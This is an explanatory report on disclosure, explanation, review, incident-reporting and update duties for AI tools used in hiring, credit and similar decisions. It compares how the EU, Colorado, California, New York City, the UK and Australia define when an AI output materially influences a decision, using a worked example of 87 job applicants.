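# Disclosure, review trails, incident duties and update rules for AI that influences high-stakes decisions

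## Decisions, the parties to them, and the duties that follow

Employers, lenders, landlords, insurers, hospitals and public agencies use AI systems to help decide who gets a job, a loan, a flat or a treatment. In many of these settings the system produces a score or a ranking, and a person considers it when making the decision. Since 2024 lawmakers in Europe, the United States and Australia have written duties for this arrangement, many of which start between late 2026 and the end of 2027. An organisation may have to tell people that it uses AI, explain a refusal, keep records, report a serious error and react when the system changes. The laws differ most on how much the system must affect the decision before these duties apply.

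A high-stakes decision is one that substantially affects a person's access to work, credit, housing, insurance, care, education, benefits or liberty. Each statute has its own narrower list. Colorado's current law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), regulates "consequential decisions" about education, employment, home sales and leases, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. California's list of "significant decisions" omits insurance and public benefits, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026). The European Union's AI Act, whose current text appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers recruitment, credit scoring, life and health insurance, public benefits, policing, asylum and the courts, among other things, but does not list housing. Decisions in a listed area may still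 fall outside the law. Colorado's list includes health care and public services, but the act generally exempts organisations subject to the federal health-privacy law HIPAA, and the state's Department of Law considers that it does not bind state and local governments, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026).

The output is what the AI system produces for one case, such as a score, ranking, classification, prediction, recommendation or draft. Colorado and California use the term automated decision-making technology (ADMT) for tools that process personal data to make or inform decisions.

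Every such decision involves four parties. The developer is the organisation that builds or supplies the system (EU law calls it the "provider"). The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in making decisions. The decision-maker is the person who formally makes the decision, whether or not they see the system's output, and the affected person is the one the decision concerns. One organisation can hold two of these roles. In the EU, an employer that builds a scoring tool and uses it under its own name is both provider and deployer. Colorado's act does not count that employer as a developer as long as nobody else gets the tool, but the employer still has a deployer's duties.

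### An employer with 87 applicants

Suppose an employer advertises a job and receives 87 applications. It has bought a screening tool from a software vendor that scores each applicant from 0 to 100. A recruiter sees the applicants as a ranked list, opens the top 20 files and invites 10 people to interview. The applicant in 34th place is rejected without anyone having opened their file.

The vendor is the developer, the employer is the deployer, the recruiter is the decision-maker, and all 87 applicants are affected persons. A person read the applications of 10 of the 77 unsuccessful applicants, but not those of the other 67. The recruiter was the decision-maker for those 67 only in a limited sense, having chosen to stop after reading 20 applications, while the scores determined who fell below that cutoff. The tool contained no instruction to reject anyone. The employer's location is left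 unspecified so that each law can be applied to the same facts as if it covered the employer and the applicants.

### Five duties, in order of time

Before the tool scores anyone, the employer must tell the 87 applicants that it will use AI, so that they know they can ask about it or, where the law allows, opt out. In Colorado, a prominent public notice near the application form is enough.

Once the rejections go out, the employer owes each rejected applicant an explanation and, on request, a human review, so that anyone rejected because of a wrong fact or a bad score can find the mistake and have a person correct it. An explanation covers what the employer decided, why, and what part the output played. Human review means reconsideration by a person with the authority, information and competence to change the decision. For the applicant in 34th place, the reviewer would be the first person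 to read the application. The Colorado General Assembly set a 30-day limit for the explanation and required the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

Neither is possible unless the employer kept a record of the score, the list as the recruiter saw it, the version of the tool, and the files the recruiter opened. The employer and the vendor owe this record mainly to regulators and courts, so that an outsider can check what happened. Applicants benefit indirectly. People use the record after the decision, but recording has to start with the first score.

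Suppose the employer finds in the spring that the tool had been misreading one kind of diploma, and that the applicant ranked 34th belonged in the top ten. That may be an incident, meaning a harm or rights violation connected with an AI system that triggers duties to respond or report. Under the EU scheme, the vendor would have to report it to a national authority. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists early detection of risks and quick action among the scheme's aims, which matters because other employers may be using the same tool.

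The vendor fixes the fault and releases a new version. It must tell its customers about any material update, meaning a change likely to alter the tool's outputs, performance or intended use in ways that matter to decisions. Customers need this information to check whether their notices and explanations still describe the tool they are using.

The applicant never deals with the vendor. The employer's explanation of the tool depends on what the vendor has told it, and Colorado's act requires the employer to pass on the tool's name, version and data sources only to the extent that the vendor supplied them. But the employer keeps the duty even when it buys the tool from a vendor. National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) describes an October draft of the state's rules under which an employer that hires from a staffing firm's AI-made shortlist stays responsible for compliance.

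### Where the duties came from

Several of these duties are older than commercial AI. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 required a business that turned someone down because of a credit report to say so and name the agency that supplied the report, and 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act gave refused borrowers a right to the reasons. Those duties follow from the refusal, whatever method the lender used. European data protection law instead addressed automated decisions specifically. The Data Protection Directive of 1995 gave people a right against significant decisions based solely on automated processing, and Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has continued that right since 2018. Human involvement could take a decision outside the rule, so courts and regulators had to work out how substantial that involvement needed to be. According to a comparison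 of the laws on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles, the EU's Court of Justice held in the SCHUFA case that an automatically generated credit score could itself qualify as a decision in some circumstances.

Hiring was an early subject of AI-specific statutes. National Law Review (2026) dates Illinois's law on AI video interviews to 2020 and New York City's Local Law 144 to 2023. Two much broader laws followed in mid-2024, Colorado's first AI act in May and the EU AI Act in June. Both covered tools that only assist a person's decision, and both put duties on the developer as well as on the organisation using the tool. As of December 2026, neither law's core rules on high-stakes decisions have ever applied, because Colorado repealed its act before the start date and the EU postponed its rules until the end of 2027 at the earliest.

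### The main laws in December 2026

| Law | Scope | Status on 5 December 2026 | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as amended in July 2026 | Providers and deployers of AI systems, with the heaviest duties for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits | In force, with later dates for high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 in general; 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
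| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers and deployers of ADMT that materially influences a consequential decision; no size threshold | Signed 14 May 2026; rules adopted 19 November; a court order holds back enforcement | 1 January 2027 |
| California ADMT regulations | Larger or data-heavy businesses whose ADMT replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in a significant decision | Final | 1 January 2027 |
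| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Automated technology in employment decisions, among other subjects | Enacted 27 May 2026 | 1 October 2026 for the act; 2027 for the automated-decision duties |
| Australia, Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024 | Organisations under the Privacy Act whose computer programs make, or substantially and directly help to make, decisions that significantly affect people | Enacted; the rule on automated decisions starts within days | 10 December 2026 |
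| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | In force | 5 February 2026 for the automated-decision provisions |

These laws differ in scope, so the same employer may be covered by one and not another. California's regulations bind a business only if it has roughly $28 million in annual revenue, handles the data of 100,000 or more consumers or households a year, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information. A small firm with 87 applicants could easily fall below all three thresholds and still owe every duty in Colorado, where, as Zweifel-Keegan notes, the act covers nonprofits too. Australia's new rule requires only that organisations describe their automated decisions in their privacy policies. The UK act loosened the rule Britain inherited from the GDPR and permits most decisions without meaningful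 human involvement, provided that the organisation informs people and lets them contest the result before a human.

The National Law Review table lists Connecticut's act as in force from 1 October 2026, while Mondaq gives 2027 as the start of its automated-decision requirements. The act most likely takes effect in stages, with the employment duties starting after the general effective date.

### What the EU postponed

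The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, which matter for the hiring case, begin on 2 December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that these rules do not apply to a tool already on the market by then unless someone substantially modifies it after that date, and that systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. The vendor in the hiring case could therefore keep selling an unchanged 2026 tool for some time.

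Article 73, on reporting serious incidents, and Article 86, on the right to an explanation, matter a good deal to rejected applicants. The Omnibus did not postpone either by name. The amended Article 113 delays Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Both articles are outside those sections and fall under the general start date of 2 August 2026, which SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) describes as unchanged. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives August 2026 as the start of incident reporting. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives 2 December 2027 for the listed uses.

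The later date is probably right in practice. Article 73 binds providers of high-risk AI systems, but Article 6, which defines those systems, is in the part of the act that the Omnibus delayed. Until Article 6 applies, no system is high-risk and no provider has to report. The deployer's duty to alert the provider to a serious incident is also delayed, so a provider with an earlier duty to report might never hear of the problem. There are still arguments for August 2026. Annex III, which lists recruitment, is headed "High-risk AI systems" and is outside Chapter III, and Article 86 refers to systems listed in that annex. Legislators could also have named Articles 73 and 86 if they had wanted to delay them. A rejected applicant who demanded an explanation under the AI Act today would have an arguable but, on balance, weak claim. The applicant's GDPR rights do not depend on which date is right.

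### Colorado's repeal and the xAI lawsuit

Colorado's 2024 act, SB 24-205, would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. Deployers would also have had to run risk-management programmes and complete annual impact assessments. The legislature delayed the act's effective date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. On 9 April 2026 xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued the state's attorney general, Philip Weiser, to block the act. *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (Cahill, 2026) lists four constitutional claims: compelled speech, regulation of conduct outside Colorado, vagueness, and unequal treatment, because the act exempted uses meant to increase diversity. *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the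 US Justice Department joined the case with its own equal-protection complaint about two weeks after xAI sued.

Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement for the Colorado AI Act on 14 May. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law replaces the duty of care, impact assessments and notices to the attorney general with duties to notify, explain and offer review. Much of xAI's complaint targeted the discrimination duty, so a new challenge would have to focus more on the remaining disclosure requirements.

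xAI's lawsuit continues although the act it challenged has been replaced. On 27 April the US District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) barred the attorney general from investigating or enforcing against violations that occur up to 14 days after it rules on xAI's coming motion for a preliminary injunction. The order also covers any replacement enacted in the same session. The court gave xAI 28 days from "final adoption of rulemaking" to file the motion. Davis Wright Tremaine counted from the new statute and put the deadline at 11 June, but the court's wording points to the rules, and Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) interprets it that way. The Department of Law adopted the rules on 19 November, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), which would give xAI until 17 December 2026. If xAI files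 nothing, there will be no ruling to start the 14 days, and someone will presumably have to ask the court to lift the restriction.

The act still takes effect on 1 January 2027. An employer that rejects the applicant in 34th place that month without notice or explanation would be violating it. But while the order stands, the attorney general could not open an investigation into a violation from the protected period, either then or later. The applicant could not sue under the act either, because it creates no private right of action.

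## When an AI output counts as a material influence

An employer owes a rejected applicant a notice, an explanation or a review only if the AI tool's score had enough effect on the rejection, and laws differ on how much is enough. European data protection law has the narrowest rule, which covers a decision only if no person took a real part in it. Colorado's rule is the widest and covers almost any output with more than a trivial effect. If a recruiter reads an applicant's file closely and also looks at the score, the employer may therefore have duties in Colorado but none under the European rule.

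### Decisions "based solely on automated processing"

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, a company cannot avoid this restriction just by having an employee click "confirm", although a literal reading of the article would allow it. The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal similarly found that Uber had not shown that its staff played much more than a symbolic role in deactivating drivers' accounts. Britain's 2025 act defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it.

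The EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 in a different way in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score, and the applicant asked the agency how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret and argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost every case. The judges also thought SCHUFA's view would leave a gap in protection, because the bank could not explain a method it had never seen, and the agency, which could, would have no duty to.

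The court did not define "strongly". The ruling plainly covers a lender that follows the score nearly every time, and it probably doesn't cover one that treats the score as a minor item among ten. In the hiring case, the employer runs the vendor's tool itself, so there may be no equivalent of the split between agency and bank. But the court's reasoning still helps the applicant in 34th place, because the recruiter relied entirely on the ranking for everyone below 20th.

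### Replacing a person's judgment: California and New York City

California regulates technology that replaces or "substantially replace[s]" human decision-making. The word "substantially" widens the rule only a little. Under the definition, as Zweifel-Keegan explains, a business substantially replaces human decision-making only if it uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement.

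California's test for human involvement has three parts, according to Taft, Stettinius & Hollister's *Reminder* (2026). The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, must examine it along with any other relevant information, and must have the power to decide differently based on that examination. A recruiter who looks only at a ranking fails the second part. A recruiter who opens the file, understands the score and is free to ignore it meets all three, even if the score settled the decision, because the test does not depend on whether the output changed the reviewer's mind.

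New York City's Local Law 144 covers hiring tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decision-making. Under the city's rules, a tool does this when the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors. Unlike California's test, this one depends on how much weight the output gets, so a tool can be covered even if a person reviews its output. But it excludes, for example, an output that counts for 30% of a decision in which an interview counts for 40%.

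### Principal basis, and Australia's "substantially and directly related"

Under M-25-21, a 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, a US federal agency's use of AI is "high-impact" if the output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights or access to housing, credit and jobs. Because the wording is "a" rather than "the" principal basis, an output could qualify even if an interview was equally important. The memorandum binds only federal agencies, so it would apply to the hiring case only if the employer were one.

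Australia's new rule covers computer programs that make a decision or do something "substantially and directly related" to making it. A program that schedules interviews isn't covered, because its link to hiring is direct but not substantial. The explanatory memorandum to the bill describes a program that is a key factor in a person's decision. This is a looser test than a principal basis, because a decision can have several key factors. The Australian parliament could set a wide test because the resulting duty is so light, requiring only a description in the privacy policy.

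### The EU AI Act's "materially influencing"

The EU AI Act lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, for which AI systems are high-risk by default. Article 6(3) exempts a system from high-risk status if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". A recital explains that such a system does not affect the substance of a decision or, therefore, its outcome.

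Four kinds of system can qualify for this exception:

- a system that performs a narrow procedural task, such as spotting duplicate applications;
- a system that improves the result of work a person has already finished, such as polishing the wording of a document;
- a system that detects patterns in past decisions or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence a finished assessment without proper human review;
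- a system that does preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing or translating files.

A system that profiles people cannot use any of the four exemptions. The GDPR defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, including performance at work. A tool that scores job applicants does this, so it is always high-risk, regardless of how much the recruiter relies on it. In this respect, the European rule is wider than Colorado's for scoring tools.

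The provider also classifies the system once, before selling it, according to its intended purpose, whereas Colorado's test depends on how a particular output affected a particular decision. The Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for publishing guidelines with worked examples, which left providers to judge borderline cases, such as summarising tools, from the legal text alone.

### Colorado's "non-de minimis factor"

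The Colorado General Assembly's definition of "materially influence" has two requirements. The AI output must be a "non-de minimis factor" used in making a consequential decision, and it must affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying" or otherwise meaningfully altering how someone makes the decision. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count.

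The part about outcomes is ambiguous because it starts with the outcome and ends with how the decision is made, as though changing the process were one way of changing the result. Suppose a ranking only alters the order in which a recruiter reads all 87 files. This changes the process but may not change the result for any applicant. The ranking probably still counts as a material influence under the text, because ranking is on the list.

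The act also excludes fourteen basic technologies from ADMT, including calculators, databases, spell-checkers, and spreadsheets that need human analysis and do not use machine learning. It excludes tools that a person uses solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information, as well as activities relating to fraud-prevention technology. A bank that turns a customer away because a fraud model flagged the application may therefore have no obligations under the act, however much the flag influenced the decision.

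The phrase "materially influence" came from a policy group convened to replace the 2024 act, which had used the term "substantial factor". That term required only that the system assist in a decision and be capable of altering it, according to Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*. The new definition sets a higher bar because the output must actually affect the outcome.

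#### The two standards of August 2026

How small is "de minimis"? The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two answers for comment.

Under Standard 1, a de minimis factor has only a "trifling, trivial, or incidental impact" on the outcome. An AI output can still count as a material influence if other factors mattered more. Under Standard 2, a de minimis factor is any factor that is "not a substantial factor", and an output may not count if independent factors played "a significantly larger role". If a recruiter gives the interview 80% of the weight and an AI score 20%, the score is a material influence under Standard 1 but may not be under Standard 2.

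Both standards contain the same presumption, which applies if an output constrains the options, sets a threshold, or produces a rank, score, recommendation or other inference, and three further conditions hold:

1. The output is about the person affected.
2. The decision-maker reviewed it before or during the decision, or someone used it to screen the data the decision-maker saw.
3. It is consistent with the outcome.

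The deployer can then rebut the presumption with evidence. Under Standard 1, the deployer might show that the decision-maker recorded a judgment before seeing the output, never saw it, or decided against it. A documented and consistently applied cut-off, such as a minimum grade average, would also help. Under Standard 2, the deployer would show that the decision-maker analysed substantial information other than the output, that the outcome fitted that information, and that the decision-maker had the authority and understanding to decide on it. Byte Back (2026) judged that, given how companies work today, Standard 2 would be the easier way to fall outside the act. That seems right, because many recruiters read files but very few record a judgment before looking at the score.

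Standard 2 fits the statute less well. In ordinary legal use, "de minimis" means too small to matter, and a factor can be well above that threshold without being substantial. The act that legislators were repealing used the phrase "substantial factor", so they could have kept it if they wanted that test. The Department can reply that the legislature gave it authority to clarify the term, and that the separate requirement that the output affect the outcome already suggests more than a trace of influence.

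#### The October draft and the adopted rules

The Department's interim draft of 6 October adopted Standard 2's definition but kept much of the evidence listed in Standard 1. According to Mondaq (2026), a deployer may point to whether the decision-maker consulted the output, independently analysed substantial primary evidence, applied a consistent threshold, or went against the output. The draft also added two considerations that can count against a deployer: whether internal materials direct staff to treat the output as authoritative, and whether the tool processes data that the decision-maker could not reasonably review or replicate.

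That last consideration could matter a great deal. Although a recruiter can check a score built from a two-page CV, nobody can check one built from thousands of data points on past employees, so a claim to have independently confirmed such a score would be hard to believe.

The draft applied the presumption strictly in its examples. In one, described by National Law Review, a tool scores candidates for promotion, and the presumption applies even if the manager interviews everyone and reads their files. It also applies to a tool that sorts applicants from "strongest" to "weakest" without giving a number, so the employer in the hiring case would not avoid it by dropping the 0-to-100 score and keeping the ranked list.

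The rules that the Department adopted in November become final 20 days after publication. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026), an output counts as a material influence under the adopted rules if the person responsible for the decision reviews it, if someone uses it to filter, organise or narrow the information considered, or if someone uses it to decide without meaningful human involvement. The third condition covers systems that reject people automatically. Because no decision-maker reviews anything in those systems, the presumption in the August wording, read literally, could have missed the most automated decisions. Barnes & Thornburg do not address whether the adopted rules keep October's definition of a de minimis factor.

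### Business groups and consumer advocates on the presumption

Industry's main complaint is that agreement between a person and the tool triggers the presumption of material influence. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. A trained reviewer who independently reaches the tool's conclusion still triggers it, and this will happen more often with more accurate tools. Crenshaw added that the presumption weakens the incentive to have people review outputs at all, and asked the Department to drop consistency with the outcome as a trigger.

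CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, asked for a tighter threshold in general. It objected that Colorado's threshold is significantly lower than California's and that companies would face different rules in each state.

On the other side, the privacy group EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay jointly filed comments urging stronger rules. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that some witnesses on 26 October defended the presumption for certain types of output, while others wanted the rules to depend on actual reliance on the output.

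Crenshaw is right that agreement does not prove influence. But the presumption only decides who must produce evidence, and the employer holds the interview notes, time stamps and instructions to staff that would provide it. A rejected applicant has none of these, and the attorney general would have to obtain them. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) adds that a company would have little reason to use a tool if its output were usually a negligible factor. An employer that pays for a ranking and then claims it made no difference should have to show why.

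The worry about incentives is more convincing. Human review can take a tool outside California's rules, but not outside Colorado's act. This weakens the incentive to review files in Colorado, but some incentive remains because reading them produces the evidence for a rebuttal.

### The 87 applicants under each test

The tests give different results for the 67 applicants whose files nobody opened and for the 10 whom the recruiter turned down after reading their files. The table assumes that each law applies to this employer and, for Colorado, uses the October wording.

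| Test | Applicant in 34th place, file unopened | Applicant in the top 20, file read, then rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR: solely automated | Probably covered; the recruiter considered only a place on a list | Probably not covered |
| California: replaces or substantially replaces | Covered; the recruiter analysed no other information | Not covered, if the recruiter understood the score and was free to depart from it |
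| New York City: substantially assists or replaces | Covered; the rank was the only criterion | Depends on whether the score outweighed every other criterion |
| US federal agencies: a principal basis | Covered | Depends on the weight of the score |
| Australia: substantially and directly related | Covered | Covered; the duty concerns kinds of decision, not individual cases |
| EU AI Act: materially influencing | Covered once the high-risk rules apply; the tool profiles applicants | Covered, for the same reason |
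| Colorado: non-de minimis factor | Covered; the ranking determined which files the recruiter saw | Uncertain; the recruiter may have gone against the output |

The choice of words hardly matters for an applicant whom the tool ranks 34th when the recruiter stops at 20. The employer's best defence under the GDPR is that a person chose to stop there, but that choice was about the recruiter's time and involved no judgment of the applicant. A Colorado employer might likewise describe "top 20 only" as a consistently applied cut-off, but that cut-off depends on the tool's ranking, unlike a minimum grade average.

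The law differs most for applicants whose files the recruiter did read. In Colorado, oddly, the presumption probably does not arise for someone ranked third and rejected, because the rejection conflicts with the good score. The case is harder for someone ranked eighteenth of 87 when only 10 could be invited, because that rank is good but also predicts a rejection. The rules will need to define what a ranking is "consistent with" when places are limited.

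### Five hard cases

Suppose the tool gives no scores but writes five lines on each applicant, and the recruiter rejects the applicant in 34th place because the summary leaves out a required licence that the applicant holds. Colorado's exclusion for summarising tools seems to apply, even though the omission decided the case. Both the statute and the August draft refer to "human review of administrative processing", but Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's version has "or" in place of "of". If "of" is correct, the exclusion might not cover hiring at all. A separate exclusion has no such limit and covers summaries that contain no score, recommendation or other inference affecting the outcome. The Colorado Department of Law proposed to define "other inference" as an opinion, characterisation or non-objective conclusion. That definition would include "communicates well" but not a missing line, although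 one could argue that choosing five facts out of sixty is itself a judgment about what matters.

The EU AI Act's exception for preparatory work is also generous, since it depends on what the provider intended the system to do. California's narrower test might cover this case, because a recruiter who reads only the summary has not analysed the other relevant information and so does not count as human involvement under the law.

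If the recruiter reads all 87 files and records 10 names before opening the ranking to compare, no test based on influence covers that use of the score. Standard 1 gave this as an example of rebuttal evidence. The case is harder if the recruiter then swaps two names after seeing the ranking, because the decision was still open when the score appeared, and the score may have been decisive for the two people involved. The EU AI Act would treat the tool as high-risk in both cases if its intended purpose was to score applicants.

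*An output that agrees with an independent judgment.* The recruiter sees the score first, reads the file with care, and agrees. Often even the recruiter doesn't know whether they would have decided the same way without the score, because people in experiments tend to drift towards advice they have seen. California's test doesn't require an answer to that question and counts the recruiter's work as human involvement. Standard 2 gives nearly the same result. Standard 1 requires persuasive evidence that the judgment was independent, which is hard to supply afterwards.

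If the software shows the recruiter only 20 applications, the recruiter never sees an output about anyone else. An employer could have tried to rebut the presumption on that basis, because Standard 1 listed "did not view the ADMT output" among the grounds for rebuttal. That reading would defeat the presumption's express reference to screening. According to Barnes & Thornburg, the adopted rules also name filtering as a separate way for an output to count as a material influence.

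Crenshaw wanted the act to exclude simple if-then rules because such tools exercise no discretion. This is reasonable for a filter that checks whether a box marked "licensed nurse" is ticked, since a person chose the rule and the computer only applied it. In the hiring case, the employer set the rule "must have a relevant degree", but the tool inferred whether each document met it, and it misread one kind of diploma.

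A hiring manager might informally paste five CVs into a general chatbot and ask who is strongest. Colorado excludes general chatbots if nobody markets, configures or intends the technology for consequential decisions and an acceptable use policy forbids such use. The vendor may satisfy both conditions, but the statute refers to technology not "intended by a person" for such a decision, and the manager did intend that use. The exclusion also seems to be written for chatbots that serve consumers. Barnes & Thornburg warns that a manager who ranks applicants this way may create obligations for the employer, even if the manager then interviews candidates independently.

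The employer would then be a deployer without knowing it, with no notice on its website and no documentation from the vendor. In Europe, it could also take on the heavier duties of a provider, which Article 25 of the AI Act imposes on an organisation that changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk. It is doubtful that one prompt does this, but a manager who uses a saved set of instructions for every vacancy looks much more like someone who has built a recruitment tool.

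### Arguments for a low and a high threshold

The argument for a low threshold runs as follows:

1. Someone refused a job, a loan or a home should be able to find and correct an error that contributed to the refusal.
2. An AI output can carry an error into a decision even when a person decides and other factors weigh more.
3. The deployer can find out how much the output counted, and the affected person cannot.
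4. Notices and explanations cost little compared with a wrongful refusal.
5. So the duties should begin with any output that is more than trivial, and the deployer should have to prove that it made no difference.

Premise 4 is the weak one. A notice takes little work, but writing 77 explanations and providing a human review for everyone who asks takes a lot. If nearly every employer uses some scoring tool, nearly every job advertisement will carry the same notice, and applicants will learn to skip it. This is a stronger objection to attaching every duty to the low threshold than to the threshold itself.

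The argument for a high threshold has a different starting point:

1. The particular danger of automation is that no person considers the individual case.
2. A competent person who examines the evidence and has authority to decide removes that danger.
3. Employers and lenders have always used imperfect aids, such as references and written tests, and an AI score that a person weighs is another of these.
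4. Duties on every such aid discourage tools that may be more consistent than unaided judgment.
5. So the duties should apply only where no such person took part.

One objection to premise 2 is that regulators can verify the conditions for independent judgment far more easily than the judgment itself. A reviewer can have training, authority and an open file, and still approve each score in 20 seconds. Employers also decide for themselves whether they meet the threshold. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in New York City and found that only 18 had posted the bias audit that Local Law 144 requires of those it covers. Because the threshold is high, they could not tell how many of the rest were breaking the law and how many had concluded that their tools did not "substantially assist" anyone.

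Credit reports also count against premise 3. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires notice even if a credit report was only "in part" the reason for a refusal. That threshold is at least as low as any in Colorado's act. Lenders have managed to comply for half a century, though they have standardised reports and a few large agencies, which hiring does not. It is probably better to set a low threshold for notice and explanation and a higher one for costly individual review. Colorado's limit on review, "to the extent commercially reasonable", is a rough version of this.

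## Measuring influence when a person makes the final decision

Whatever threshold a law sets, someone has to work out how much an AI output contributed to a person's decision. The natural test is counterfactual. An output influenced a decision if the decision would have been different with a different output or none. Lawyers call this the but-for test, and it is by far the most common explicit test of factual causation in tort and criminal law, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*.

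Anyone who measures a tool's influence first has to choose a comparison, because asking what would have happened with a different output can give a different answer from asking what would have happened without the tool. If the tool had correctly read the diploma of the applicant in 34th place, that applicant would have ranked in the top ten and the recruiter would have opened the file. If the employer had owned no tool, the recruiter might have read all 87 files, or only the first 20 to arrive, in which case the applicant's file would have had about a 23% chance of being read. Courts face the same problem, because supposing that an event did not happen does not settle what would have happened instead.

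### When two factors would each have been enough

Suppose a recruiter rejects everyone who scores below 50 and everyone who lacks a required licence. An applicant scores 40 and has no licence. The recruiter would still reject the applicant if either the score or the licence alone were different, so the but-for test implies that neither factor caused the rejection, which is absurd. Legal theorists call this overdetermination, and their standard example is two fires that join and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone.

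The best-known repair is the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A factor is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that was enough to produce the result but would not have been enough without that factor. The set itself need not be necessary for the result. Here, the score of 40 and the rule about scores below 50 are together enough for a rejection, but the rule alone is not, so the score is a cause. The missing licence passes the test in the same way. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law: Preemption, Lawful Sufficiency, and Causal Sufficiency*, reported that most scholars considered Wright's analysis an improvement on the classic account by H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré.

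Employers are likely to argue that the recruiter would have rejected the applicant anyway, and the test also covers this defence. Suppose the applicant in 34th place lacked the licence too. The recruiter might have rejected the application for that reason, but never opened the file, so the missing licence played no part. The ranking caused the rejection, even though the applicant would have fared no better without it.

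For a duty to explain, NESS seems a better fit than the but-for test. An applicant with two faults on file needs to know about both, since correcting only one won't get them an interview. But NESS only establishes whether a factor was a cause, not how much it mattered. A score worth 2% of the total counts as a cause if it changed the outcome, so the test can't be used to decide which influences are "de minimis". American courts have sometimes asked instead whether something was a "substantial factor", the phrase in Colorado's repealed act, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls that test circular and vague. Under another variant, a factor counts as a cause if the probability of the harm would have been different without it. This works well for rankings. One applicant would have had a 23% chance of being read if applications were read in order of arrival, and the ranking cut that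 chance to zero.

### Four measures

Researchers can't rerun a decision to see what the person would have decided without the score, so they look for influence across many decisions. They use four measures, each with stricter data requirements than the last.

The *agreement rate* is the share of final decisions that match the output. An employer can usually calculate it from records it already has.

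The *switch rate* is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes their decision to match the advice. Measuring it requires recording the person's decision before they see the advice. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) used the standard design, in which 348 participants made a prediction, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, then saw advice from one or more AI systems and decided again. This is close to what Colorado's Standard 1 would have rewarded, a judgment on record before the recruiter looks at the score. One weakness of the design is that someone who has just committed to an answer may resist the advice more than a recruiter who sees the score first.

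The *weight of advice* applies to numerical judgments. It is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the person covers when revising:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a recruiter first rates an applicant at 70, sees a score of 40 and settles on 55, the weight on the score is (55 − 70) ÷ (40 − 70), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the recruiter ignored the score, and 1 means the recruiter adopted it. The weight is undefined if the first rating equals the score. A related method fits one set of weights to many forecasts. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants who saw recommendations from two AI systems put a weight of 0.35 on their own first forecast, and 0.37 and 0.28 on the two recommendations.

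The *randomised difference* compares files reviewed with the AI's output to files reviewed without it, with each file assigned at random. It does not require the reviewer to make a first judgment, and it is the only one of the four measures that directly tests what happens when the output is absent.

All four measures work best when the output is a number or a yes or no. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that text from a language model can be partly correct or a matter of opinion. It is hard to say what "agreeing" with a five-line summary of a CV would mean.

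### An invented example, and a real court

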